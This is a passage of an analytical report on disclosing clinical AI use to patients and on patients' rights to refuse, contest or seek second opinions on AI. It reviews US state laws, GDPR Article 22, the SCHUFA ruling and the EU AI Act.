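Telling every patient about every tool would be impractical, and asking permission for each one would be even more so. Mello, Danton Char and Sonnet Xu therefore propose sorting tools by two criteria, according to *Consent All the Way Down*, a critique published by Stanford Law School. The first is how likely the tool is to cause physical harm, after allowing for errors that staff will catch. The second is whether patients can do anything useful with the information, such as opting out or checking the output themselves.

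| | Patient can act on the information | Patient cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk | Ask for consent | Give notice |
| Lower risk | Give notice | Neither |

Mello and colleagues recommend telling patients when AI has drafted an email to them, because a patient who knows this may be more likely to question something odd. They recommend the same for AI summaries of nursing notes. A daughter who knows that AI wrote the summary of her mother's care might check it for omissions and alert the next nurse.

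A simpler approach is to decide by risk alone. Kusterbeck, writing for the medical publisher Relias Media, describes a proposal by a specialist named Rose to involve patients more as the risk from AI increases. This works for an optional tool that could cause serious harm, but less well for a sepsis alert. Spector-Bagdady and London point out that neither patients nor clinicians can usually opt out of such alerts, which are built into the record system. Asking a patient to consent to an alert that will run anyway would be pointless and possibly misleading. The second question in Mello and colleagues' scheme avoids this problem and also helps identify low-risk tools, such as message drafting, where patients can help catch mistakes.

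Their first question is harder to answer. Patients would need to be notified about the sepsis alert if it counted as high-risk, but not if it counted as low-risk. A nurse can check a false alarm before it does much harm, but when the tool misses a case, she gets no alert to check. The risk therefore depends on how closely staff watch patients who have no alert, and few hospitals are likely to have measured that.

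*Consent All the Way Down* makes this criticism more generally. Mello and colleagues rely on human review to keep many tools in the lowest tier, but acknowledge that automation bias and lack of time can undermine that review. Hospitals would sort the tools, and the "neither" tier involves the least work. In a 2025 survey by the CHIME Foundation, only 8% of health care organisations were very confident that they could identify emerging AI risks. The critique also questions whether the daughter could recognise an error in a nursing note. It proposes that competent intermediaries assess tools for patients, but acknowledges that these don't yet exist in health care.

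The criticism is a good reason to check how hospitals sort tools into tiers, but a weaker reason to abandon tiers, because without them a hospital would have to disclose every use of AI or none. A hospital could publish how it sorts tools and the evidence for sorting them that way, and tell patients about a tool by default until it had tested how often staff catch the tool's errors. The daughter may miss a wrong dose but notice that the summary leaves out her mother's fall, and she is more likely to check the summary if she knows software wrote it.

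### State disclosure laws

Courts have not created a duty to tell patients that AI was used, but legislatures can. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that state legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, and that governors in 22 states had signed 33 of them by the end of July. Many concern insurers or chatbots. The laws on disclosure to patients differ considerably in what they cover.

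#### California

California's AB 3030, which took effect in January 2025, applies when a health facility, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to write or speak to patients about their health. The text of *California Assembly Bill 3030 (2024)* in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, requires a disclaimer that AI generated the message and instructions for reaching a human. The disclaimer must appear at the start of a letter or email and throughout an online chat. The law exempts messages about appointments, billing and other administrative matters, as well as any message that a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed.

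The law covers the use of AI to write messages to patients, but not its use in medical judgements. The doctor in Cohen's example could follow the software's recommendation and explain the surgery in her own words without owing the patient a disclaimer. The exemption for reviewed messages also covers many of the AI-drafted emails for which Mello and colleagues recommend notifying patients. The exemption usefully gives hospitals a reason to have someone read each draft, but a nurse with 40 to approve may not read them carefully.

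California has since added rules against AI that could lead patients to think they are dealing with a licensed professional, as Akerman's *New Year, New AI Rules* explains. Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*, from 8 October 2026, describes three more newly signed laws that affect AI in health care.

#### Texas

Texas does regulate AI in medical judgement, through *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since September 2025. The law lets health care practitioners use AI for diagnostic purposes, including treatment recommendations based on a patient's record. They must review records that AI creates and tell their patients that they use the technology. In Texas, Cohen's doctor would have to disclose the software. The law doesn't specify when or how, or require her to mention the software's error rate. Courts can impose penalties of up to $5,000 for each negligent violation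 and $25,000 for each knowing or intentional one.

A second Texas law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is broader because it covers any AI used "in relation to health care service or treatment". The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) requires the provider to disclose this use no later than the day treatment starts, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. Patients cannot sue under this law. Only the state's attorney general can, and a provider who fixes the problem within 60 days of a warning avoids a lawsuit.

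The health care provision is hard to apply to tools such as sepsis scores. It borrows its disclosure from a rule that requires government agencies to tell people they are interacting with an AI system, but a patient whose sepsis risk is scored by AI doesn't interact with the system. Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* notes that the law is unclear about how physicians should disclose. The borrowed rule allows disclosure through a link to a web page, so a clinic might well try to comply by putting a link in its intake paperwork.

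#### Therapy and insurance

A 2025 Illinois law requires therapists who use AI to tell patients which tool they use and for what purpose, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Gilly on Consent to Clinical Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which summarises an article by Travis Gilly. A mention of AI among unrelated material in a general form doesn't count as consent. But the law exempts physicians, so it applies to an advanced practice psychiatric nurse and not to a psychiatrist, even if both use the same software. It is hard to see why this difference would matter to a patient.

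Other state laws take effect on 1 January 2027. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) reports that Arizona will require behavioural health professionals to obtain and document informed consent before providing services that involve AI. Utah will require health insurers to tell patients and providers whether they use AI to review requests for advance approval of treatment. Utah's notice could be more useful to patients than most AI notices, because a patient whose insurer refuses to pay has a specific decision to challenge.

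### Overload, alarm and shifted responsibility

Mello and colleagues warn that disclosing every AI tool could overwhelm patients, according to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*. Patients admitted to hospital already have a lot to take in, and a long list of software may distract them from the risks of an operation. Online privacy notices are a discouraging precedent, since reading every policy an average American encounters would take about 30 working days a year, according to a 2008 estimate cited in *Consent All the Way Down*.

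The usual answer is to disclose less and do it when it matters. A patient could hear about AI at the point where it affects a decision, in a few sentences:

> Software marked two spots on your scan. Dr Osei also read the whole scan and thinks both are harmless. You can ask her how often the software is wrong, or ask for a second reading.

This patient learns what the software did, who checked it and what she can do next. The reply works only if hospitals limit such notices to the few tools that matter. It does not justify a law as broad as the second Texas one, which could cover dozens of tools in a single admission.

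A more serious worry is that disclosure could alarm patients needlessly and harm their health by leading them to turn down sound advice. Stanford Health Policy cites a survey in which 60% of US adults said they would be uncomfortable with their doctor relying on AI. Patients have also rated AI-drafted messages as more empathetic than doctors' own, then rated the same messages lower after learning that AI was involved.

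Some of this reaction may be reasonable. A patient can value a kind message partly because she thinks a person meant it, and a lower rating doesn't mean she was harmed. The worry is stronger for treatment decisions, where a doctor can reduce it by explaining the evidence for the tool when disclosing its use. If a tool has no evidence behind it, the patient's alarm is justified. Cohen doubts that many people would avoid medical care altogether for fear of hidden AI, but researchers would have to measure how often disclosure makes patients refuse good treatment.

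The third objection is that disclosure may protect hospitals more than patients. Hatherley warns that it could let those responsible for a badly used system avoid accountability for the harm. A hospital might argue that the patient knew about the software and went ahead. Spector-Bagdady and London describe a form of "front-door consent" in which the patient must accept a hospital's AI on arrival or go elsewhere. A patient who arrives by ambulance can't go elsewhere. Whether she should have a right to refuse only the AI is a separate question.

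Spector-Bagdady and London argue that disclosing a tool to patients does not lower the standard of accuracy and reliability it has to meet. A surgeon who warns of bleeding is still responsible for cutting an artery carelessly, and a hospital that tells patients about its sepsis score should still be responsible for a badly chosen threshold. Legislators could write this into disclosure laws. California's AB 2575 would bar hospitals and developers from blaming a health worker for not overriding the tool, and a similar clause could bar them from arguing that the patient had been warned.

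## The arguments for and against a patient's right to refuse AI

A patient who objects to AI could be asking for any of four things, which place very different demands on a hospital. Suppose software flags a shadow on a man's lung scan, and his doctor agrees and recommends a biopsy.

| Claim | What the man says | What the hospital has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a treatment | "I don't want the biopsy." | Leave it out |
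| Refusing AI involvement | "Don't run the software on my next scan." | Switch it off for him, if it can |
| Demanding a human-only pathway | "I want people to do all of this without AI." | Keep staff, time and sometimes equipment for him |
| Contesting a result | "That's an old scar. Look again." | Have someone with the power to change the plan reconsider it |

A competent adult has a settled right to refuse a treatment or a test, such as a biopsy, for any reason, including distrust of the AI software their doctor used. But declining the biopsy doesn't keep AI out of the patient's care, because the software has already influenced what the doctor noticed and offered. Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026) argue in *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* that objecting to a language model is not much like refusing a particular test or treatment. The same model may be involved in the notes, the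 literature search, the risk score and the list of treatment options.

A human-only pathway usually costs the most, since the hospital must keep staff who can do every step without AI. Refusing AI involvement can cost almost nothing, as when a doctor turns off an ambient scribe and types the note herself. But the refusal becomes a demand for a human-only pathway if nobody is free to do the software's work.

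### Ploug and Holm's case for refusal

Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm defended a right to refuse AI in diagnosis and treatment planning in a 2020 article that several later writers take as their starting point. Hatherley (2023), in *Data over dialogue*, explains that the right has a weak version, which lets patients refuse diagnosis or planning done entirely by AI, and a strong version, which lets them refuse any AI involvement. The weak version would change little for now, because most tools assist a clinician, but it may matter more soon, since Utah already has a pilot in which AI renews prescriptions autonomously.

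Ploug and Holm give three arguments, which rest on patients' values, on bias and on concern for society.

#### The argument from values

1. The right treatment for a patient depends partly on what she values.
2. Physicians help patients work out what they value, and act on it, by talking with them.
3. An AI system can't hold that kind of open-ended conversation, and it can't reliably get her values from anywhere else.
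4. A patient is entitled to protect herself from treatment that doesn't fit her values.
5. She may therefore refuse to have AI diagnose her or plan her treatment.

In support of the third premise, Ploug and Holm point out that medical records rarely include patients' values. Social media posts are often private, people use them to make a good impression, and preferences change. But language models can now talk with a patient at length about what matters to her, so the premise is much weaker than it was in 2020. It still holds for a sepsis score or a program that reads scans, because neither takes her wishes into account.

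A doctor who discusses a patient's priorities and checks the AI's output before acting on it gives her the protection she needs, so the argument doesn't show that AI should be kept out of her care. Ploug and Holm accept that the argument supports only the weak version. The teacher with cancer of the larynx needed a doctor to ask how much she valued her voice, but she had no reason to want the doctor to ignore the survival figures.

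#### The argument from bias

1. AI systems can work less well for some groups of patients, and their opacity makes this hard for clinicians to notice.
2. Patients should decide for themselves whether to run that risk.
3. Human clinicians are biased too, but teamwork, consent rules, training in ethics and law, and fear for their reputations restrain them more than anything yet restrains AI.
4. Patients may therefore refuse AI for as long as this remains true.

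Only the third premise is in dispute. In a later article, *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, Hatherley replies that these restraints have not been very successful at reducing bias in medicine, and that many of them also apply to AI. A doctor who uses a tool may still work in a team, and a developer whose tool is biased can lose lawsuits and customers. He adds that experts tend to distrust algorithms, so a doctor may be more likely to act on her own prejudice than on a biased output. But that distrust doesn't protect patients much if she can't tell which outputs are biased.

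A hospital can run a tool on thousands of past records and compare its errors between groups of patients, which is much harder to do with a doctor. But fewer than half of the American hospitals surveyed in 2023 had checked their models for bias. The argument from bias is therefore much stronger against a tool that nobody has checked than against one that the hospital has tested on patients like the one refusing it.

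Ploug and Holm think this argument, too, supports only the weak version, because a physician can scrutinise the output. But it seems to support more than that. If the first premise is true and clinicians have trouble noticing bias, their scrutiny won't reliably catch it.

#### The argument from concern for society

1. Some patients have rational concerns about what AI will do to medicine or society.
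2. People should be free to act on rational concerns, including in their own care.
3. A patient can act on such a concern by refusing to let AI take part in her care.
4. She may therefore refuse any AI involvement, however accurate the AI is.

A concern counts as rational if the patient can explain consistently how society might end up in a bad state, and the explanation fits the scientific evidence and the reasonable judgement of informed people. Ploug and Holm's examples include physicians losing their skills, less human care, and AI taking over diagnosis altogether. Patients in the focus groups for *Patients’ Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics* were generally open to AI, but their major reasons for rejecting it included staff cuts and the replacement of radiologists.

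Ploug and Holm offer five reasons for the second premise. Democracies should be responsive to their citizens' rational concerns, and people exercise their autonomy when they act on those concerns. Health services already accommodate minority convictions, such as those of Jehovah's Witnesses, who refuse blood transfusions. Refusals might also help to prevent the harms that patients fear. Finally, rational concerns respond to evidence, which Ploug and Holm see as a further reason to let people act on them. The comparison with Jehovah's Witnesses gives limited support, because they are refusing a treatment, which patients already have an undisputed right to do.

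Hatherley mainly objects that the argument would justify far too much. People have long had rational concerns about managed care, in which American insurers hold down costs by limiting the doctors and treatments they cover. But those concerns don't entitle a patient to refuse managed care and have the same insurer pay for her treatment on other terms. The objection defeats an unlimited right to refuse, but it doesn't show that a hospital may ignore a concern it could easily accommodate. Hatherley himself accepted Ploug and Holm's argument in his 2023 thesis and used it to support a duty to tell patients about AI.

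### A different basis for the same right

A reply in the same journal, also from 2020, agrees that patients should be able to refuse AI but rejects that the right depends on having a rational concern. If it did, somebody would have to judge each patient's ideology or religion to decide whose refusal counts. One patient might refuse the software because she fears that radiologists will lose their skills, and another because he believes God wants people to be judged only by people. Under Ploug and Holm's argument, she could refuse but perhaps he could not, even though the two requests would cost the hospital the same. The reply bases the right on individual autonomy and social pluralism, so neither patient would have to show that their concern is rational.

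This is fairer, but it broadens the right, so its limits matter more. The reply proposes that the right should not apply where it would conflict with a physician's duty to avoid unnecessary harm and futile treatment, where honouring it would cost too much, or where it would deprive other patients of adequate care. A hospital that accepted this view would focus much more on the consequences of honouring a patient's objection than on the reasons for it.

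### When the AI outperforms the doctor

Suppose, to use invented figures, that radiologists working alone miss 10 of every 100 cancers and the software misses 5. The argument from values still gives the patient a reason to discuss her treatment with a doctor, but no reason to refuse the more accurate reading of her scan. The argument from bias fails if the software is also more accurate for patients like her, but may still hold if it is better only on average. The concern for society doesn't depend on the software being less accurate, and better software may even strengthen it by giving hospitals more reason to do without radiologists.

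A patient who refuses the software may not be giving up much. If 1 in 100 people who have the scan has cancer, relying on an unaided radiologist raises her chance of having a missed cancer by 1 in 2,000 (0.01 × 0.05), which someone with strong objections could reasonably accept. If her symptoms already put the chance of cancer at 50%, the increase is 1 in 40. The hospital should tell her about this risk. But competent adults may refuse treatments that would do them far more good, so the risk to herself doesn't justify overruling her.

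Ploug and Holm (2023), in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, also defend a right to receive an AI diagnosis, which looks like the opposite of a right to refuse one. They argue that if AI is likely to do better than a doctor, patients should have a right to its diagnosis even if no doctor can explain it, because health services exist to provide the best care they can and the public will expect them to use the better method. Ploug and Holm intend this right to complement Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions made solely by machines. The two rights are compatible for an individual patient, who can choose which to use, but a hospital that honours both has to run two services, one with AI and one without.

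### Claims to be left alone and claims on staff

Temsah and colleagues distinguish two kinds of objection. A patient makes a negative claim when he asks the hospital to stop doing something, such as sending his records to an outside company's language model, and a positive claim when he asks for staff, time or equipment. They think a negative claim can carry a lot of weight, particularly when it concerns privacy or a consequential automated decision. They consider a positive claim harder to justify, and don't think a refusal necessarily obliges a hospital to maintain a full parallel service without AI.

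Opponents of a right to refuse also doubt that patients are entitled to control the tools a clinician reasons with. Patients have strong claims over what happens to their bodies, who sees their information, and decisions that directly affect their care, but a claim over how the doctor thinks is less well established. One patient in *Expectations and attitudes towards medical artificial intelligence*, a qualitative study of stroke care, said that nobody asks patients whether the doctor may use a computer or what he may read. Few other participants mentioned such limits on patients' control, and many thought that patients or their proxies should have a say in data collection and medical decisions.

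As with disclosure, the comparison with reading fits a doctor who asks a language model a general question, but not software that determines which scans a radiologist examines closely. Temsah and colleagues themselves find a closer parallel in trainees who take part in surgery. Patients should therefore have more say when a tool replaces more of a clinician's judgement.

A hospital's staffing decisions can turn a negative claim into a positive one, which complicates the distinction. Suppose a department has six radiologists, any of whom can read a scan unaided. A patient who asks them not to use the software adds a few minutes to their work. If the hospital then lets three of them go because the software has made them faster, meeting the same request requires staff it no longer has. Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, argues that a right to refuse is meaningful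 only if a clinically reasonable alternative exists. On that view, a hospital could take away the right by cutting the staff who provide the alternative.

Hospitals can't keep every old method forever, and few patients would expect them to keep developing X-rays on film. But a hospital should consider the loss of choice before it cuts staff, while the option is still inexpensive to keep. Most participants in *Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*, a survey at a single centre, wanted to be able to opt out, although many said they would prefer AI if it could find disease that doctors might otherwise miss.

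### Hard cases

#### AI inside the scanner

Some scanners use AI to construct the image before anyone interprets it. Hatherley argues that if AI becomes part of ordinary X-ray, MRI and ECG machines, offering an alternative would mean maintaining two sets of equipment, which would harm other patients' care. Holm accepts that AI built into equipment can take away a patient's liberty to get a diagnosis without it. But he and Ploug apply the right they defend to diagnosis and treatment planning, not to all equipment that contains AI. This limit seems sensible, because the patient can still ask a radiologist to interpret the images unaided, or decline the scan.

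#### An emergency

Suppose a woman with signs of a stroke arrives at a hospital that has software to check brain scans for a blocked artery and alert the specialists. A long conversation about AI could delay treatment enough for her to lose the use of an arm. Yu accepts that emergencies call for exceptions, but warns against assuming that safety automatically overrides autonomy. If the woman can still make decisions and refuses AI, and a radiologist is already at the screen, staff can respect her wish without delay. If the nearest radiologist is an hour away, they should tell her in a sentence or two what waiting could do to her. In most emergencies nobody will raise the subject, and staff should use the software and explain it later.

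#### An unconscious patient or a child

If the stroke patient is unconscious and nobody knows her views, staff should use whatever gives her the best chance. The decision is harder if her son says that she hated the idea of computers in medicine. Many Jehovah's Witnesses carry a card refusing blood, and a hospital can act on it because it is clear what they are refusing. A refusal of AI is much vaguer, since she may have objected to a chatbot replacing her doctor but not to an alert that brings a specialist sooner. Unless the son can say which she meant, his report is a weak reason to withhold something that could save her.

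Yu also raises the case of an adolescent who is happy with AI but whose parents are not. The parents' objection should count for less than an adult's refusal of AI in her own care, because the child would bear the risk. Deferring to the parents does no harm if the software makes little difference, but if it is much more accurate, they would need a better reason than a general dislike of AI.

#### A patient whom the validation data barely cover

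Temsah and colleagues argue that refusal can be a rational response to uncertainty for patients from groups underrepresented in the data used to develop or validate a model. Suppose the software misses 5% of cancers overall but 15% in one small ethnic group, while radiologists miss 10% both overall and in that group. A patient from that group who refuses the software has made the right medical choice, even though the hospital can truthfully tell her that the software outperforms its radiologists overall.

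Her claim on a radiologist's time is stronger than most, because without it the hospital would give her a worse service than everyone else. Often, as in Cohen's breast cancer example, nobody will know how the software compares with doctors for her group. The hospital should then admit this, offer her an unaided reading if it can, and start collecting the results needed to make the comparison.

#### Doctors who have lost the unaided skill

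Temsah and colleagues warn that clinicians may lose skills as AI becomes normal, which would make refusal riskier. A radiologist who has relied on software for ten years may miss more cancers without it than her predecessors did. A hospital could then still offer a human-only pathway that is no longer safe. This would be especially awkward for patients who refuse AI out of concern for society, because the deskilling they feared would have left them without a good alternative.

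Radiologists have a reason to keep reading some scans without AI, regardless of how many patients refuse it, because the hospital will need that skill when the software fails or goes offline. This practice would protect every patient and also keep refusal possible for the few who want it.

### What refusals cost other patients and the refusers

In a department with no spare radiologist, a refusal makes other patients wait longer. Suppose the department reads 200 scans a day, and each takes four minutes with the software and ten without it. Each refusal adds six minutes of work. If 2% of patients refuse, the department loses 24 minutes a day, enough time to read six other scans with the software. If 20% refuse, it loses four hours, or 60 scans. A hospital might easily manage the first but not the second, so a right that is workable while few people use it may need limits if many do.

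Some experts in Redrup Hill and colleagues' workshops on the sponge test went further. They said that Britain's National Health Service doesn't generally let patients choose how laboratories analyse their samples, and that emphasising choice could be unethical when resources are so short. Participants also recognised that it might be unethical to leave people who distrust AI with no alternative. One way to reconcile these views is to let patients who refuse AI wait until a radiologist has time, provided that their scans aren't urgent, so that they bear most of the burden of their choice.

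Refusals could also skew the data. If members of a group distrust the software and refuse it more often, the hospital will have fewer results showing how well it works for them. The next version could then be even less reliable for that group, including for those who accept it. But a patient can refuse to let AI influence her care without refusing to let anyone use her data. She could have a radiologist read her scan unaided and still allow the hospital to run the software on it later, as a test. The hospital should ask her about the two separately.

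Temsah and colleagues fear that people who decline AI could receive second-class care. They say that refusal should not lead to coercion, disadvantage or a reduction in otherwise appropriate care, and that hospitals should monitor whether refusers do worse. They also acknowledge that a patient may have to accept a slower review. These positions are compatible if refusers wait longer only because unaided reading takes longer. A hospital would be penalising refusers if it left them until last to discourage them, or sent them to its least experienced doctor.

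Another risk is unequal access. Yu points out that patients with less digital literacy are the least able to use such rights, even when everyone has them on the same terms. For example, a patient who struggles with the language on the form may not realise that she can ask about the software.

### Second opinions and contestation

By 2023 Ploug and Holm had come to think that refusal was not the best protection against a tool's mistakes. They argued for a second opinion instead:

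1. People have a right to protect themselves effectively against harm.
2. AI will inevitably harm some patients through inaccurate or biased decisions.
3. Informed consent and the right to refuse AI protect patients less effectively than a second opinion would.
4. A second opinion is an effective protection against some of this harm.
5. There is no compelling reason against introducing it.
6. Patients should therefore have a right to a second opinion when AI takes part in their diagnosis.

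They support the third premise in three ways. A patient who refuses AI avoids its errors but can't get them corrected. She also gives up its benefits. And as those benefits grow, more people will accept AI to get them, so the right to refuse will protect fewer people in practice. These are good points about a patient who wants an accurate diagnosis, but they have little bearing on one who objects to what AI is doing to medicine. Ploug and Holm treat her refusal as a separate, political right that she holds as a citizen.

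The second premise is also true of doctors, so Ploug and Holm have to explain why AI is a special case. One reason they give is that a doctor can reconsider, whereas a model with fixed settings will give the same wrong answer every time it gets the same data. This slightly overstates the difference, because the treating doctor can still reconsider, and correcting a mistake in the patient's record may change the model's output. Their point about automation bias is more convincing, because a doctor who has come to rely on the tool may repeat its answer when asked to reconsider.

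Ploug and Holm suggest that the second opinion could come from another AI system, which would cost less than a physician's time. It might also be fast enough for urgent cases, where second opinions are rarely possible now. The second system would have to be independent of the first. If each misses 10 of every 100 cancers and their errors are unrelated, both will miss only one, but if they make the same errors, both will miss all ten. Two systems trained on similar records would probably fall somewhere in between, and Ploug and Holm acknowledge that researchers still have to work out what counts as independent. When the systems disagree, somebody must decide between them, which will often take up the physician's time that the second system was supposed to save.

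Ploug and Holm would ideally let patients choose whether an AI or a physician gives the second opinion, but they think patients may eventually be entitled only to one from an AI. A second opinion from an AI would be enough for a patient who worries about accuracy, but it would not help a patient who objects to AI itself.

A right to contest AI results is less of a burden on the hospital, because only patients who dispute a result use it. Ploug and Holm argue that a patient who contests a diagnosis needs to know about the system's data, performance and possible biases, and how the system and the staff divided the work. Holm's fuller list also includes what would lead the staff to reconsider the decision. If the man with the shadow on his lung learns that the software wasn't given his earlier scans, he can ask a radiologist to compare them, and he may be spared a biopsy without the hospital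 having to run a second service.

A second opinion and contestation both depend on the patient suspecting that something is wrong. A man whose doctor tells him that his scan is clear has little reason to ask for another look, so neither is likely to help him if the software missed a tumour. A patient who refused the software beforehand would at least have had an unaided reading, though it might have been more or less accurate. Contestation can also come too late, since nobody can reverse an operation.

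Ploug and Holm have since joined three other researchers in proposing several rights. The Royal Society of Medicine's *AI in healthcare needs patient centred regulation to avoid discrimination* lists among them the rights to an explanation, to give or withdraw consent, and to a second opinion. Patients could also refuse diagnosis or screening that uses publicly available data without their consent, which might cover a program that searches social media posts for signs of depression. A hospital could honour that refusal by not running the program.

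## What the law and clinics allow a patient to refuse

The law gives a patient who wants to keep AI out of her care much less support than Ploug and Holm's arguments do. She can refuse a test or a treatment, but it is often unclear whether she can refuse the software that interprets the test. Even where a clinic offers a choice, its forms and record system may make it hard to refuse.

### Refusing a test and refusing its analysis

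English common law protects the right to refuse a treatment, but Redrup Hill and colleagues found it less clear whether this right extends to how a laboratory analyses a sample. They see no reason a patient couldn't object to AI reading her slides, but she has no legal right to have the laboratory process them another way. A patient offered the sponge test could decline to swallow the sponge. If she swallowed it and then objected to the software, the hospital might not have to find a pathologist to analyse the sample instead, and she could end up without a result.

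*A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* (van Kolfschooten, 2024) describes a similar position in the EU. The right to physical integrity lets a patient refuse surgery by an autonomous robot, but it doesn't guarantee her a human decision or treatment without AI. Confidentiality rules don't help much either, because they let doctors discuss a patient within the treatment team without telling her, and the same exception may cover giving her data to an AI tool.

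### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The GDPR offers something closer to a right to refuse. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision if three conditions hold:

1. There is a decision about the person.
2. It is based solely on automated processing of personal data.
3. It has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way.

The second condition seems to exclude most clinical AI, because a doctor or nurse usually acts on the output. But the European Data Protection Board, which issues guidance on the GDPR, counts human involvement only if it is meaningful. The person must be competent to judge the decision and have the authority to change it.

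In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted Article 22 in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. SCHUFA supplied the scores and banks decided whether to lend, but the court held that producing a score could itself be a decision, because banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was low. A company can therefore fall under Article 22 even if someone else makes the final decision.

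Van Kolfschooten applies this reasoning to medicine. An AI system that sets and delivers insulin doses on its own is a clear case. A program that labels a skin lesion benign or malignant is a less clear case if a dermatologist also examines the lesion, because the answer depends on how much weight she gives the label. Automation bias could make her involvement less meaningful than it looks. Van Kolfschooten expects that the question will probably have to be decided case by case, but thinks SCHUFA allows a broad reading that favours patients.

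If the test is how closely clinicians follow an output, hospital records could settle some of these cases. If dermatologists depart from the program's label in only one of 200 cases, the label is working much like a credit score, but if they depart from it in 40, they are making the decision themselves. Oddly, patients would gain rights against a tool as doctors came to trust it, even if they trusted it because it was accurate. A patient would also have trouble proving her case without the hospital's figures. Sepsis alerts would probably stay outside Article 22 because nurses often dismiss them.

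Even where Article 22 applies, a hospital can generally use automated decisions based on health data if the patient explicitly consents, or if a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest, provided there are suitable safeguards. A patient who consents can still ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. These protections are limited. Van Kolfschooten points out that the GDPR, unlike health law, doesn't make valid consent depend on access to an alternative treatment. She also cites a study in which clinicians had great difficulty recognising biased AI models, even with explanations, so the human who intervenes may confirm a biased model's mistake.

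Article 22 has a practical advantage over most patients' rights. Patients can complain without hiring a lawyer, because health care institutions have data protection officers and each country has a data protection authority.

Participants in Redrup Hill and colleagues' workshops saw a conflict between the British version of Article 22 and the National Health Service, which offers patients little choice about how they are diagnosed. Parliament has since replaced that version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, but kept tighter limits on decisions that rely on health data.

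### What the EU AI Act adds

The AI Act contains no right to refuse AI. Its main right for individuals is the right to an explanation. Under *Article 86* (AI Act Service Desk), a person can require the deployer of a high-risk system to explain the main elements of a decision based on the system's output and the role the system played in it. This right applies only when the decision significantly affects the person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

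Article 86 covers only the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act. Most AI medical devices count as high-risk under a different part of the Act, so a patient generally can't use Article 86 to ask about software that read her scan. She may be able to use it against an insurer, since an Austrian government manual includes health and life insurance among its examples of AI-supported decisions (Ministry of Social Affairs, 2025).

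Emergency triage is harder to classify, because a triage tool can be a medical device and also fall under Annex III. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) reports that draft European Commission guidelines treat systems that infer a patient's health from signals such as an electrocardiogram as a form of biometric categorisation, which is also an Annex III use. If the final guidelines keep this reading, Article 86 could cover some diagnostic tools after all.

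Article 86's starting date is also open to argument. European Parliament's *AI Act* gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's general date of application, and European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) did not postpone Article 86. But it did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. A patient can therefore invoke Article 86 now, but a deployer could argue that no system is legally high-risk until those rules apply. No court seems to have settled the point.

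*Towards an EU Charter of Digital Patients’ Rights* (van Kolfschooten, 2024) proposes a separate charter, partly because the Act regulates products more than it protects patients. The charter, which the EU has not adopted, would include a right not to be subject to automated medical decisions and a right to meaningful human contact.

### Whether any legislature has created an opt-out

No American state seems to have given patients a general right to keep AI out of their medical care by late 2026. The Texas laws require providers to disclose AI, and California's law requires AI-written messages to include instructions for reaching a human, but neither state's law lets a patient insist on a diagnosis without software. In 2024, van Kolfschooten found that national health laws in the EU did not directly give patients a way to refuse care based on AI-assisted decisions.

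The American laws closest to a right to refuse AI concern therapy. Illinois already requires therapists to get consent for some uses of AI, and Arizona will require it in behavioural health from January 2027. A duty to obtain consent implies that the patient can withhold it, but not necessarily that the therapist must keep treating her without the software.

### AI scribes

Recording laws, rather than AI laws, are most likely to protect a patient who doesn't want an ambient scribe. American federal law generally allows a recording if one participant agrees, and the doctor can be that participant. California, Florida, Pennsylvania and several other states generally require everyone in a private conversation to agree, which would include a parent or interpreter in the room.

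A proposed class action filed in San Diego in November 2025 accuses Sharp HealthCare, a local hospital group, of using an AI scribe to record patients without their consent. It also alleges that patients' notes falsely stated that they had agreed. The allegations point to a weakness in how clinics document consent. If a template adds the same consent statement to every note, the chart can't show which patients the clinic actually asked.

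A clinic could ask about the scribe in its registration forms, but it is better for the doctor to ask in the room, provided she asks before starting the recording and says that she is happy to type the notes herself. A patient who signed a form three days earlier may not connect it with the phone on the desk. If the patient changes her mind halfway through, the doctor should stop the recording and tell her what will happen to the part already made.

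Temsah and colleagues say research is still needed on how many patients would decline a language model and why. A clinic could count its own refusals fairly easily, but it should also record how staff asked patients. A low refusal rate among patients who learned about an AI scribe only after it was running would be weak evidence of what they wanted.

### AI in screening programmes

In screening, the patient usually doesn't meet the person who reads her image. A woman has a mammogram and goes home, and the software may analyse it before she has a chance to ask about it. The invitation letter is therefore the best place to offer a choice. Otherwise, her only way to refuse may be to skip the mammogram, which is a far greater loss to her than going without the software.

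The case for a choice also depends on what the software does. Van Kolfschooten describes systems that sort images into positive and negative and show the original to a health professional only in borderline cases. If such a system clears a woman's mammogram, no person has looked at it. She would have a much stronger claim under Article 22 than a woman whose mammogram a radiologist had also read, though van Kolfschooten treats the article's application to partly automated systems as uncertain.

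Trials usually give people more choice than routine programmes do, because research ethics rules normally let participants decline or withdraw. A woman might be able to refuse to have software read her mammogram during a trial, but lose that option once her screening programme adopts the software. The programme could keep the option with little extra work if few women used it. Many European programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram. Suppose a programme that screens 100,000 women a year replaces the second radiologist with software. If 1% of the women refuse the software, radiologists have 1,000 extra readings to do, which take about 17 hours at a minute each. If 30% refuse, the extra readings take 500 hours.

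The programme would also learn who refuses. The women most likely to refuse may belong to groups for whom the software has little validation data. If so, the programme should test it better on those groups.

### Opting out of data sharing

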